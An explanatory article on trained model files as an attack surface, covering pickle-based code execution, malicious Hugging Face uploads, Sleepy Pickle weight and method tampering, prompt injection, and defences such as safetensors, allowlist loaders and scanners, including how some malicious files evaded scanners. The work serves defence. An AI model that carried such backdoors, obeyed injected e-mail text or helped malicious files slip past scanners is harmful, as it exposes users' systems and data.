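# Trained model weights and model files as an executable attack surface

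## What a model file contains and when data acts as code

A large language model predicts text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a modest model has several billion of them. Many developers publish their weights, usually on a model hub, so that anyone can run the model on their own hardware. A model hub is a website that hosts models much as a software repository hosts programs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, at around 2.1 million in January 2026.

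A download from a model hub is mostly data, made up of gigabytes of numbers and some settings. People tend to vet programs before running them but treat data as safe to open. That habit can mislead them with models, because some files hold instructions for a Python interpreter and some carry a script that runs each time a user sends a message. The weights also determine what the system writes. All of these are part of the model's attack surface, meaning the places where an outsider can insert something that changes what the system does.

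### The parts of a model file

The term *model file*, or model artefact, covers everything that travels as "the model", whether that is one file or thirty.

Weights make up nearly all of a model file's bytes. They are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers, with several tensors for each layer of the network. A configuration specifies the architecture and its dimensions so that software can build the right network for the tensors. The tokenizer contains the table and rules for converting text into tokens (fragments, each with an ID number) and back. It includes special tokens, such as the one a model emits to end its reply. The chat template is a small program, usually written in the templating language Jinja2, that converts a conversation into the single text a model receives.

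Some models also come with Python modules. A configuration can describe standard layers, but researchers who invent a new attention mechanism have to ship the code that applies the weights. Otherwise, Siddiq and colleagues point out, every user would have to reimplement it.

A typical repository on Hugging Face keeps the weights in safetensors, a format that stores only a header and raw numbers, alongside a few settings files. GGUF, a format common for compressed models, puts everything into one file. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, lists the contents in order: a short header, a list of named settings, a list of each tensor's name, shape and position, and then the numbers. The chat template is one of the named settings, stored as a string of text in the same list as the author's name and the licence. The template for Google's Gemma 4 contains about 250 lines of script,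 according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a 2026 guide from the developers of an inference library.

Assistant-7B is a hypothetical chat assistant with 7 billion weights. Its developer publishes it on a public hub at 16 bits per weight, in a 14-gigabyte file. A volunteer then quantises it, storing each weight in about 4 bits, which shrinks the file to roughly 4 gigabytes but slightly changes every stored value. The volunteer uploads the result as `Assistant-7B-Chat-v1.0-Q4_0.gguf`. A small firm downloads that file and runs it on a rented server, where the model reads incoming e-mail, drafts replies and can call a few tools.

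### From publication to inference

At publication, software serialises the model, turning objects in memory into bytes for storage. Assistant-7B is serialised twice, because the volunteer's conversion tool reads the developer's weights, configuration, tokenizer and template and writes a new file. The hub's scanners may then read the upload. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face uses a general virus scanner and scanners specific to pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format.

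A client program downloads a model by copying its files into a local cache, and it does not need to interpret their contents. Later runs can load the files from the cache without contacting the hub, so a bad copy stays in use until somebody replaces it.

Loading a model means deserialising it, or rebuilding it from its bytes. An inference engine such as llama.cpp loads a GGUF file by parsing the header and settings, and it can map the tensor data straight into memory and use it as the weights without conversion. Someone who prefers the developer's original repository will probably use Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. Transformers first reads the configuration and builds the matching architecture, as The Coatless Professor's *Transformers Cheatsheet* explains, and then fills in the weights. Two parts of a repository can run as code during loading. A pickle file executes instructions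 as it loads, and Python modules run with the user's privileges if the user has enabled the option to trust remote code.

When a user sends a message, a Jinja interpreter runs the chat template, which turns the list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", into one continuous text with markers at the boundaries. NobodyWho stresses that any chat application therefore has to include a programming-language interpreter and run it every time the conversation grows. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two assistants that share the same base model but expect different markers. One expects a pair of markers around each user message, and the other expects a marker for the speaker's role before every message. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set.

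Inference comes last. The tokenizer turns the formatted text into numbers, and the engine passes them through the layers, multiplying and adding with the weights to produce a probability for every possible next token. A sampler picks one, and the cycle repeats until the model emits its end token. If the model has tools, some of its output is a request in a fixed format, such as a function name with arguments. The engine parses that request and the application carries it out.

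### Interpreters, expressive power and mutability

An interpreter is a program that reads a sequence of symbols and acts on it, so whoever writes the symbols steers the program. Data becomes an attack surface when an interpreter acts on it, which depends on the program that reads the data as much as on the data itself. For example, llama.cpp's server runs the template in a GGUF file, so the template steers the server. An older function in the same project produces a handful of chat formats from fixed C++ code, and an application that relies on this function does not run the template.

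Harmless data can also become dangerous when the program that reads it changes. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) recall the Good Times hoax, a warning about an e-mail that would wreck the computer of anyone who read it. Experts rightly laughed at it because e-mail was plain text and no mail program executed it. A few years later, mail programs began to display web pages with active content, and the advice not to open messages from strangers became sensible.

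Two properties decide how much such a surface matters. The first is expressive power, meaning what the data can make the program that reads it do. Kellas and colleagues tie a model format's security to this property. Safetensors needs very few operations to load a model because it encodes only weight values, while pickle permits nearly arbitrary operations.

Expressive power also limits what a defender can check. Language-theoretic security is a research programme that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. Every component that handles input contains some recogniser for the inputs it accepts. According to a synopsis at Dartmouth, simple languages need only simple recognisers, which programmers can get right. If the input language is as powerful as a general programming language, recognising valid inputs is undecidable, which means that no amount of testing or effort can produce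 a program that does it correctly in every case.

The second property is mutability, meaning who can change the bytes and when. A GGUF file is easy to alter. A Debian manual page for a GGUF metadata tool lists options to write out a model with a new chat template, with different special tokens or without chosen settings. The firm that downloaded Assistant-7B cannot detect a change to the weights by comparing its copy with the developer's, because quantisation has already changed the stored values. The specification expects tensor data to be "close or identical" to the original and asks for deviations to be recorded, but the person recording them could be dishonest. A cryptographic signature can tie a file to a signer from the moment of signing, but it does not reveal earlier changes.

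How much of a model file an attacker can change is independent of how much control the file gives them over the program that loads it. For example, anyone who re-uploads a 7-billion-parameter model in safetensors format can change every weight, but the weights give them hardly any control over the loading program.

### Weird machines

Programs can also contain interpreters that nobody intended to build. Security researchers call these weird machines, a phrase that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. Bratus and colleagues describe an exploit as a program for such a machine, written as crafted input. One of their examples is `printf`, the C function that prints text according to a format string. The function contains a small parser for that string, and one of the codes it accepts writes a number into memory instead of printing one. If a programmer passes untrusted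 text to `printf` as the format string, whoever supplied the text can use that code to write to memory.

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, supplied a formal definition in 2017. A programmer has in mind an intended machine, with certain states and certain moves between them. The program emulates this machine on a real computer, which has far more states. Dullien divides the computer's states into three sets that do not overlap:

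Q = Q_sane ∪ Q_transitory ∪ Q_weird

Sane states each represent a state of the intended machine, and transitory states are steps between sane states. All other states are weird, which means they have no meaning in the design. A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The program then keeps applying its ordinary operations to states they weren't designed for, and each new input selects the next operation. The result is called a weird machine. An attacker exploits the program by choosing a suitable sane state, entering a weird state from it, and then sending inputs that break a security property. Nobody knows in advance how much a given weird machine can compute, which is one reason experts often misjudge whether a bug is exploitable.

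Dullien's worked example is a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and should release a secret only to someone who submits its password. The attacker may flip one bit of the server's memory, once. One version of the server keeps its records in a linked list, where each record has three cells that hold a password, a secret, and a pointer to the next record. The flipped bit moves a pointer along by one cell, so the server treats a secret that the attacker stored earlier as a password. When the attacker submits that secret, the server deletes the misaligned record, which overwrites the defender's password with a list position that the attacker can predict. The attacker then submits that position as the password and receives the defender's secret.

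A second version keeps the pairs in a plain array. Dullien proves that the bit flip gives no significant advantage against this version, because an attacker without it could match the result with at most 10,000 extra requests, which is few compared with the about four billion possible passwords.

The attacker doesn't introduce any machine code or divert the program from its own instructions in either version. The attack on the linked-list server still succeeds, even though the toy computer keeps code and data apart. Write-xor-execute provides the same separation on real machines by allowing a page of memory to be writable or executable, but not both at once.

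Model files can give rise to weird machines when a loader has a memory bug or when a fault disturbs the memory of a running engine. Pickle files and chat templates are different because they drive interpreters designed to take instructions, and those interpreters stay in their intended states. Under Dullien's definition, this need not involve a weird machine, and there may be no bug to fix, so a defender has to use a less powerful reader or let fewer people supply its input. The distinction is less sharp in practice. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, observes that advanced exploits now mostly reuse a target's mechanisms as designed, and that the initial programming error is only one of many ways in.

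Weights are harder to classify, because Dullien can define a flaw only by comparison with the program the developer meant to write, and nobody has specified the intended behaviour of 7 billion weights state by state. But his argument that each side regards what it controls as the program and everything else as data, and that the two views are mathematically equivalent, does apply to weights. The developer of Assistant-7B programs it through the weights and regards an incoming e-mail as input, while the e-mail's author regards the e-mail as the program and the weights as data.

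### Two kinds of harm

An attacker may want to run commands on the host, the computer where the model is installed. This is called arbitrary code execution, and it gives the attacker access to whatever the user's account can reach. Kellas and colleagues report that the malicious pickle models researchers have found on Hugging Face gathered details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened reverse shells, connections that give a remote attacker a command line.

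The other kind of harm changes the model's output or actions. A tampered assistant might recommend the attacker's product, or write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. The host computer isn't infected, so a virus scanner won't detect the tampering.

Weights by themselves do only this second kind. The engine multiplies and adds them, and this arithmetic makes no system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start a process. Weights do harm through the model's outputs and the people or software that act on them. If staff at the firm read each draft before it goes out, altered weights in Assistant-7B can mislead them. If the application carries out the model's tool calls unchecked, and one tool runs shell commands, altered weights can cause the application to delete the firm's files. The extent of the damage then depends largely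 on the people who connected the tools.

### Four attackers

The publisher controls every part of the model before anyone else sees it. Siddiq and colleagues distinguish malicious developers from reputable ones whose accounts have been hijacked. A hijacked account may well be more dangerous, since users are more willing to trust remote code from a name they know.

A redistributor handles the model between publication and loading. Examples are the volunteer who quantised Assistant-7B and whoever runs a company's internal mirror of the hub. Siddiq and colleagues describe a malicious fork, in which an attacker copies a harmless model, alters its code and uploads it as an improved version. They also consider tampering with mirrors and local caches. Some attackers give their model a name that differs from a popular one by a typo.

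The co-tenant is an attacker who rents space on the same physical server as the firm. This attacker has no access to the model file but alters the copy in memory, after the file has been loaded and any checks on it are complete. The known method is Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly accessing the rows next to it. Dullien lists Rowhammer among the sources of weird states.

The last attacker writes text that the model reads, and may be a stranger who has the firm's e-mail address. This attacker needs no account on the hub or access to the server. The method is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction, although the source of that text has no authority to instruct it. Assistant-7B can forward the firm's correspondence to the sender even if its file is exactly what the developer intended and the copy in memory is identical to the one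 on disk.

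## How a pickle file runs code when it is loaded

A pickle file is a small program. Python loads it by running it on a simple interpreter called the pickle machine. Most of the machine's instructions build ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but a few can import a function by name and call it, which is enough for an attacker to run commands on the computer that loads the file.

### The pickle machine

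Each instruction is an opcode, a one-byte code that sometimes has an argument after it. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches the STOP opcode. It keeps its working values on a stack, adding and removing them at the top. It also has a memo, a numbered store from which it can fetch objects later. This allows an object that appears twice in a list, for example, to be loaded as one shared object instead of two copies. The result of loading is the value on top of the stack at STOP.

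The Python documentation's *pickletools* page, which describes a tool for listing opcodes without executing them, includes the program for the pair (1, 2). The first opcode gives the format version, and the next two push 1 and 2 onto the stack. The fourth replaces them with a tuple, Python's type for a fixed sequence of values. The fifth copies the tuple into the memo, and STOP returns it.

This machine can hardly compute anything by itself. According to the comments in Python's source code, it has no loops, conditional instructions or arithmetic. The security company Trail of Bits adds in *Never a dill moment* (2021) that the machine keeps its opcodes apart from the memory it writes to, so a pickle can't rewrite itself while it runs. The danger comes from the opcodes that pass work to the full Python interpreter.

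### Importing, calling and altering

GLOBAL reads two names from the file, that of a module and that of something inside it. The machine passes both to a routine called `find_class`, which imports the module if necessary and returns the named object. The machine then puts that object on the stack. Despite its name, `find_class` finds functions as well as classes, according to the Python documentation's *pickle* page. STACK_GLOBAL does the same but takes the two names from the stack. It belongs to version 4 of the format, which became Python's default in release 3.8.

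REDUCE removes a tuple of arguments and the function below it from the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and pushes the return value onto the stack. The short program below calls Python's `print` function, which writes text to the screen.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names `builtins` and `print` | Imports the function | `print` |
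| MARK | Marks where the arguments begin | `print`, mark |
| STRING, with the text `'hello'` | Pushes the text | `print`, mark, `'hello'` |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the mark into a tuple | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| REDUCE | Calls `print('hello')`, and the word appears on the screen | `None` |
| STOP | Returns the top item | empty |

Loading this file returns `None`, Python's empty value, because `print` returns `None`. The Python documentation has an example with the same sequence of opcodes, in which the imported function runs a shell command. That command only echoes a greeting, but a destructive one would run in the same way.

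A malicious pickle can run code and still return the expected object, rather than an empty value that a user might notice. Trail of Bits took a pickle containing a short list and added a call that prints a message. When Python loaded the file, it printed the message and then returned the list intact. An attacker can likewise add a call to a file that holds a real model, and the user still receives a working model.

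Pickle stores a function by its name only, so the file above does not contain the code of `print`. Loading fails if the computer has no module and function with the stored names. The file can therefore name only functions that the victim has already installed, but these include `exec`, a standard Python function that runs any Python text it receives as an argument. An attacker can use it to put a whole program into the file as a string, with the loops and arithmetic that the pickle machine lacks.

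A pickle can run code just by importing a module, without calling anything, because Python executes a module's statements the first time it imports it. Trail of Bits therefore regards the GLOBAL opcode as dangerous even without REDUCE. The module must already be on the victim's computer, so this probably matters most when the attacker can also put a Python file there.

BUILD changes an object already on the stack, using the value above it, called the state. If the object has a method called `__setstate__`, BUILD calls that method with the state. Otherwise it copies the state's entries into the object's attributes. Other opcodes add items to lists or replace entries in dictionaries. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts these changes as security-sensitive operations, along with imports and calls, because GLOBAL can fetch an object that existed before loading began. A pickle can then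 alter a part of the running program unrelated to the model. In the paper's example, it alters a table that Python uses to look up functions.

### `__reduce__` and the purpose of the design

Pickle has dedicated opcodes for Python's own types, but not for every class a programmer might define, so a class can specify how to rebuild its objects in a method called `__reduce__`. When Python saves an object, it calls this method, which returns a function and a tuple of arguments. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, followed by the REDUCE opcode. When the file is loaded, REDUCE calls the function with those arguments, and the return value becomes the restored object. The method can also return a state, which the BUILD opcode applies afterwards.

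Loading a pickle sometimes has to run code. The Python documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't save the open file, so the object saves the file's name and the current line number. When Python loads the pickle, the object's `__setstate__` method opens the file again and reads forward to the same line. Kellas and colleagues give an example closer to machine learning, a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file.

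In both examples, loading has to access the disk for the object to work again. The pickle machine can't distinguish a function that does this from one that deletes the disk's contents, because both appear in the file as a name followed by arguments. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a harmful function and save an object of that class. The victim doesn't need a copy of the class for the attack to work, because the file refers only to the harmful function.

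Python's developers knew about this long before anyone shared models as pickles. In *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001), a thread on Python's bug tracker, Jeremy Hylton wrote that, as far as he could tell, the original requirements for pickle did not include loading untrusted files securely. At the time, Python refused to call a function during loading unless somebody had marked it as safe. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, wanted to drop this safeguard. "Attempting to unpickle pickles from an untrusted source is insane," he wrote to the developers' mailing list in *new features for 2.3?* (2003).

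Python 2.3 removed the safeguard. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003) explained that it gave users a false sense of security. Nobody had audited the code thoroughly enough to prove that it worked, and bugs made it easy to get around. Van Rossum and Peters thought it better for people to know that a format is insecure, and they replaced the checks with a warning against loading data from untrusted sources. The documentation still has a similar warning.

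Machine-learning researchers had good reasons to use pickle anyway. It comes with Python, handles custom objects, and lets them stop a training run and resume it later, as Trail of Bits notes. The risk is small when the same person saves and loads the file. On a model hub, however, people often load files saved by someone they have never heard of, which is the situation the warning describes.

### When the code runs and what it can reach

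PyTorch, the most common library for building models, saves them with pickle by default. The file is often an archive that contains a pickle program and the raw numbers. Qin and colleagues divide loading into three stages: the library finds the pickle program, the pickle machine runs it, and the resulting objects form the model. An attacker's code runs in the second stage, before anyone has prompted the model and possibly before the model exists, so loading a file just to count its layers also runs the code.

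The pickle machine runs inside the user's Python process, so any function it calls has all the user's privileges, including access to stored passwords and the network. Recent versions of PyTorch reduce the danger by default by refusing to import functions that aren't on a short list. But some models need other functions, and Kellas and colleagues found that some libraries turn off the restriction to load these models.

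### Malicious uploads

Attackers have used this weakness on Hugging Face. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7 (last updated July 2026), describes four PyTorch files from one suspicious account. When loaded, one file ran shell commands that fetched a script from the attacker's server and executed it without saving it to disk. Another downloaded and started a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker run commands and transfer files remotely. The trojan was stored in the attacker's Hugging Face repository and contacted its controller through a commercial tunnelling service, which hid the controller's address.

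Rapid7 lists sizes for three of the files, which are between 495 and 1,583 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about these uploads. The attack would have worked only on someone who loaded the file without looking at it, or on a system that loads models automatically.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports a fake model from March 2026. The repository claimed to contain Qwen2, a well-known language model, but it held no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell to a server in Singapore. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. This is one researcher's account, and 108 downloads doesn't mean 108 victims, because downloading a pickle doesn't run it and automated tools may have fetched some of the copies.

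Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. It is hard to tell how many of these uploads come from criminals, because security researchers also upload such models to test the hub's defences or earn rewards for finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* describes two models that showed signs of being made by researchers. The software company JFrog pointed out that researchers' payloads are usually harmless demonstrations, but these two opened a reverse shell on the user's machine.

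### Sleepy Pickle

An attacker who gets code to run on an unfamiliar computer may still achieve little, because a firewall may block the code's connections or a sandbox (an isolated environment with few privileges) may keep it away from valuable files. But the attacker can count on the model being there, since it is in the same pickle file as the code. In June 2024, Trail of Bits published Sleepy Pickle, an attack that uses this fact, in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*.

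The attacker adds a function to a pickle that contains a normal model. When the victim loads the file, the function alters the model in memory, and the program then continues. The function can overwrite some of the weights, which changes what the model produces. It can also replace the model's Python methods, so the attacker's code handles every input and output while the weights stay the same.

Trail of Bits built a pickle file that, when loaded, altered the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older language model from OpenAI. The team prepared the change with a modified version of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that rewrites a chosen fact by changing a small part of a model's weights. The altered model treated drinking bleach as a cure for flu but kept its other knowledge intact. Because the change affected so few weights, the added material could make up less than 0.1% of the file. The code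 also checked the computer's time zone before it altered the weights, so an attacker could limit the attack to one region.

Two further demonstrations replaced the model's methods. In one, the altered model recorded users' private text and returned all of it when a document contained a secret trigger word. The attacker could therefore collect the data through the application's normal interface, without opening a suspicious network connection. In the other, a model that summarised web pages added malicious links to its summaries.

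The attack alters the model only in memory, so someone who compared the stored weights with the original would find no difference. Trail of Bits claims that the attack leaves no trace on the disk, but the malicious pickle is still there, and inspecting its opcodes could reveal the added function. That pickle can be a separate file that the same program loads, so the original model file may look clean even if its opcodes are inspected. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Trail of Bits doesn't report how reliably it works on other models.

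Sleepy Pickle could also affect people who never load a pickle. Suppose the volunteer who quantised Assistant-7B started from a pickle file containing such a function. If the conversion tool let the pickle call any function, the tool would load the altered weights and write them into the GGUF file. The small firm would then download a file that contained no pickle and none of the attacker's code, but did contain the altered weights. Quantisation might weaken a small change, but the firm couldn't rely on that.

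### How common pickle files are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered models only as pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors versions had about 1.7 billion. These figures count downloads per repository, so they don't show which version people loaded.

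Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3% (929 of 10,023 repositories). They also required more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but they included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures don't measure a decline, because the 2025 survey covered repositories of any age, including many from before Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. Publishers who later converted these older models to safetensors often left the old pickle files in place.

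The surveys also identified pickles differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, while Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results and tested the files that had no scan results. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because fewer than 6% of the files that Qin and colleagues suspected based on their extensions turned out not to need pickle. New repositories may well use pickle less often than old ones, but measuring the difference would require a survey that applied one method to both. Even among the new repositories, Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 pickle-based model files, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

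## Safer formats, restricted loaders and model scanners

To guard against malicious pickles, developers can move to a format that contains no program, limit what a pickle may call while it loads, or inspect the file before loading it. Changing the format gives the strongest protection, but only once someone has converted the model. Restricted loaders and scanners are still necessary because many popular models exist only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded when Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face.

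### Safetensors

Hugging Face specifies a fixed layout for safetensors files in the format's README. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which comes next and is written in JSON, a text notation for structured data. The rest of the file is tensor data. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends, counted from the end of the header.

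Suppose a model has a single tensor called `w`, with two rows and two columns, containing the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 32-bit numbers. Each value takes up 4 bytes, so the data takes up 16, and the header reads:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This text is 57 bytes long. The specification allows trailing spaces, and seven of them bring the header to 64 bytes. The whole file is then 88 bytes long.

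| Position in the file | Bytes (in hexadecimal) or text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header is 64 bytes long |
| 8–71 | The header text and seven spaces | Name, number type, shape and positions of `w` |
| 72–75 | 00 00 80 3F | 1 (first row) |
| 76–79 | 00 00 00 40 | 2 (first row) |
| 80–83 | 00 00 40 40 | 3 (second row) |
| 84–87 | 00 00 80 40 | 4 (second row) |

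To load the tensor, a program reads the length, parses the header and treats the last 16 bytes as a two-by-two array. Files for large models are read in the same way. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows part of the header of GPT-2, with an entry for a tensor of 768 32-bit numbers. Its data begins at byte 223,154,176 and ends at byte 223,157,248, a difference of 3,072 bytes, or 4 bytes for each number. The documentation also includes a short script that downloads only the length and the header, which is enough to count a model's parameters without loading it.

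Safetensors has no equivalent of the pickle opcodes that import and call functions. An attacker can put any text in the header, but the loader uses it only to find names, types and sizes. No file can therefore make a correct loader call a function, so nobody has to distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

This guarantee depends on the loader being correct. For example, a header could list a tensor as larger than its data, and a parser that doesn't check the size might then read memory beyond the end of the file. The library's Rust source code on docs.rs defines errors for headers that are not valid JSON or exceed 100 megabytes, and for tensors whose shape and number type don't match their start and end positions. If the header above gave the shape of `w` as [2,3], the tensor would need 24 bytes instead of 16, and loading would fail. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed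 independent security audits, but a program with its own safetensors parser needs the same checks.

The format doesn't protect the values from being changed. Changing the last byte of the example from 40 to C0 turns 4 into −4, and the file is still valid. The format also doesn't prove who made the file or cover anything else in the repository, such as Python modules or a chat template.

Pickle files can also reappear after a model's original developer has stopped using them. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file containing training settings, although the original developers had released all three models in safetensors.

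### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's weights-only loader still reads pickle files, but it imports only the functions and classes on an allowlist and stops with an error if a file names any other. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the description of the original change, lists the permitted types as Python's basic values and containers, along with PyTorch's tensors, parameters and a few related types. Weights alone rarely need more than this, so the loader can restore them while blocking a function that runs shell commands.

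At first, users had to turn the restriction on. It became the default in version 2.6, according to PyTorch.

To find out how many models the restriction excludes, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickles. Without loading the files, they listed the functions and classes each one named and compared them with the default allowlist. The analysis worked for 1,426 repositories, and 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model the loader would refuse. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The models used only 36 functions and classes that were missing from the allowlist, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy.

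Each of the 36 names added to the list gives attackers another function or class to use. According to PyTorch's source code, a file can call any function the user adds, and can create objects of any class the user adds and set their state. The loader's error message, which PyTorch reproduces in its documentation, gives the user the options of adding the missing name or loading the file without the restriction. It advises doing either only if the user trusts the source or the function, which someone who has just downloaded a stranger's model seldom has reason to do.

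Library developers are in a better position to decide what a loader should accept, because they know what their own files should contain. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a loader for one kind of saved training data that accepts only plain containers, numbers and PyTorch's tensor types. The developers of Flair, a text-analysis library, instead turned off the loading restriction so that their models would load. One popular Flair model has had more than a million downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to review the file's operations and the library's source code by hand to conclude that the model was harmless.

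PyTorch's weights-only loading restriction has also failed. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a model file run commands even with the restriction turned on. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The abstract of DEF CON's *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe.

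The cause was outside the allowlist. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a third-party summary of a conference talk, explains that PyTorch used separate code to process files in TorchScript, another of its formats. That code had more than 2,000 built-in operators, and researchers at Alibaba Cloud found two that let a file read and write other files on the computer. An attacker who can write files anywhere can often get one of them executed.

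PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw in weights-only loading. This mode was optional in the affected versions, so the flaw mattered most to cautious users who had turned it on. Some other projects required a specific older version of PyTorch, which left their users exposed long after the fix was available.

Researchers have since found memory errors as well. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted unpickler that lets a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run code. Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports 2026 research in which TorchScript files triggered another memory error despite the restriction. An allowlist can't stop such attacks, because it controls only which functions a file may name.

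### Deriving an allowlist from a library's source code

PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, replaces PyTorch's fixed list with a separate policy for each library's models. It derives each policy from the library's source code before anyone loads the untrusted file. A legitimate pickle only has to rebuild an object and its attributes, so PickleBall can infer most of the names the file should contain from the object's class definition.

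The analysis starts with the model's class and keeps a queue of classes to examine. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the file to import and call the function the method returns, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the file to import the class itself, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue. Each class enters the queue only once, so the analysis always finishes.

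For example, a library might define a `Model` class with one attribute, a `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall examines `Model` and permits its import, then examines `Tensor` and permits the weight-reading function. A malicious file that names a function for running shell commands violates the policy, because nothing in the definition of `Model` leads to that function.

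PickleBall keeps separate lists of permitted imports and permitted calls. The import list has to be broad because Python programs often assign attributes in ways that are hard to predict from the source code. The policy for Flair permits 1,186 imports, of which the Flair models in the test used 34. It permits 62 calls, of which the models used 6.

Programmers can also give an object attributes that aren't in its class definition, and the analysis may miss these. The loader therefore replaces any name that isn't on the import list with an inert stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve Flair models loaded successfully this way because the missing parts were training records that the models didn't need to make predictions.

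Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all the malicious ones. The weights-only loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3%). PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create a policy, a step needed only once per library version, and increased loading time by a median of 1.75%.

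Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent naming, because a file refers to some of the library's modules by full names and others by shortened ones. Qin and colleagues instead attribute them to YOLO models' use of potentially harmful functions, such as `getattr`, which fetches any attribute of an object by name. If they are right, consistent naming wouldn't be enough, and a policy for these models would have to permit a function that attackers can also use.

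The perfect blocking rate may be less impressive than it sounds, because all the malicious models in the test called functions that loading a model doesn't require, and PickleBall is designed to block such calls. Qin and colleagues later inspected the same 84 models and concluded that one was harmless. PickleBall also requires the user to know the model's class in advance, and its analysis worked on five of the 16 libraries only after manual edits to their source code.

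The main limit that Kellas and colleagues acknowledge is code reuse. An attacker who may call only permitted functions could still call them in an unusual order, or with unusual arguments, to do something harmful. Conventional exploits work this way when attackers can't add code to a program and have to chain together functions it already contains. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader but couldn't rule one out.

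### Denylists, allowlists and tracing

A scanner examines a model file and reports whether it looks malicious, but doesn't control how anyone loads the file. This suits a model hub, which receives files for many libraries and whose operators can't know how users will open them.

Most scanners extract the names of the functions and classes in a pickle and compare them with a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of dangerous names, while Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs, uses both and flags names on neither list as suspicious. ModelTracer instead loads the model and records the system calls that follow. This requires a sandbox, because any malicious code in the file runs.

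Kellas and colleagues tried two scanners on the same models as the restricted loaders.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Tracing | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | Fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |

ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious models because it raised an alarm only when a model file started a program, used the network or changed file permissions. It did not detect models that read or wrote sensitive files. The restricted loaders missed no malicious models, but they refused far more harmless ones than ModelTracer flagged. A user whose model won't load may well turn the protection off, as Flair's developers did.

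### How malicious models get past scanners

Help Net Security described two reverse-shell models that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe. The security company ReversingLabs reported the case in 2025 and called it nullifAI. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, PyTorch files are normally ZIP archives, but these were compressed with 7z, and PickleScan apparently didn't recognise them as pickles. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them either, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

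The pickle data was also broken shortly after the malicious part, so the pickle machine would run the attacker's code before reaching the error. PickleScan apparently couldn't analyse broken pickles.

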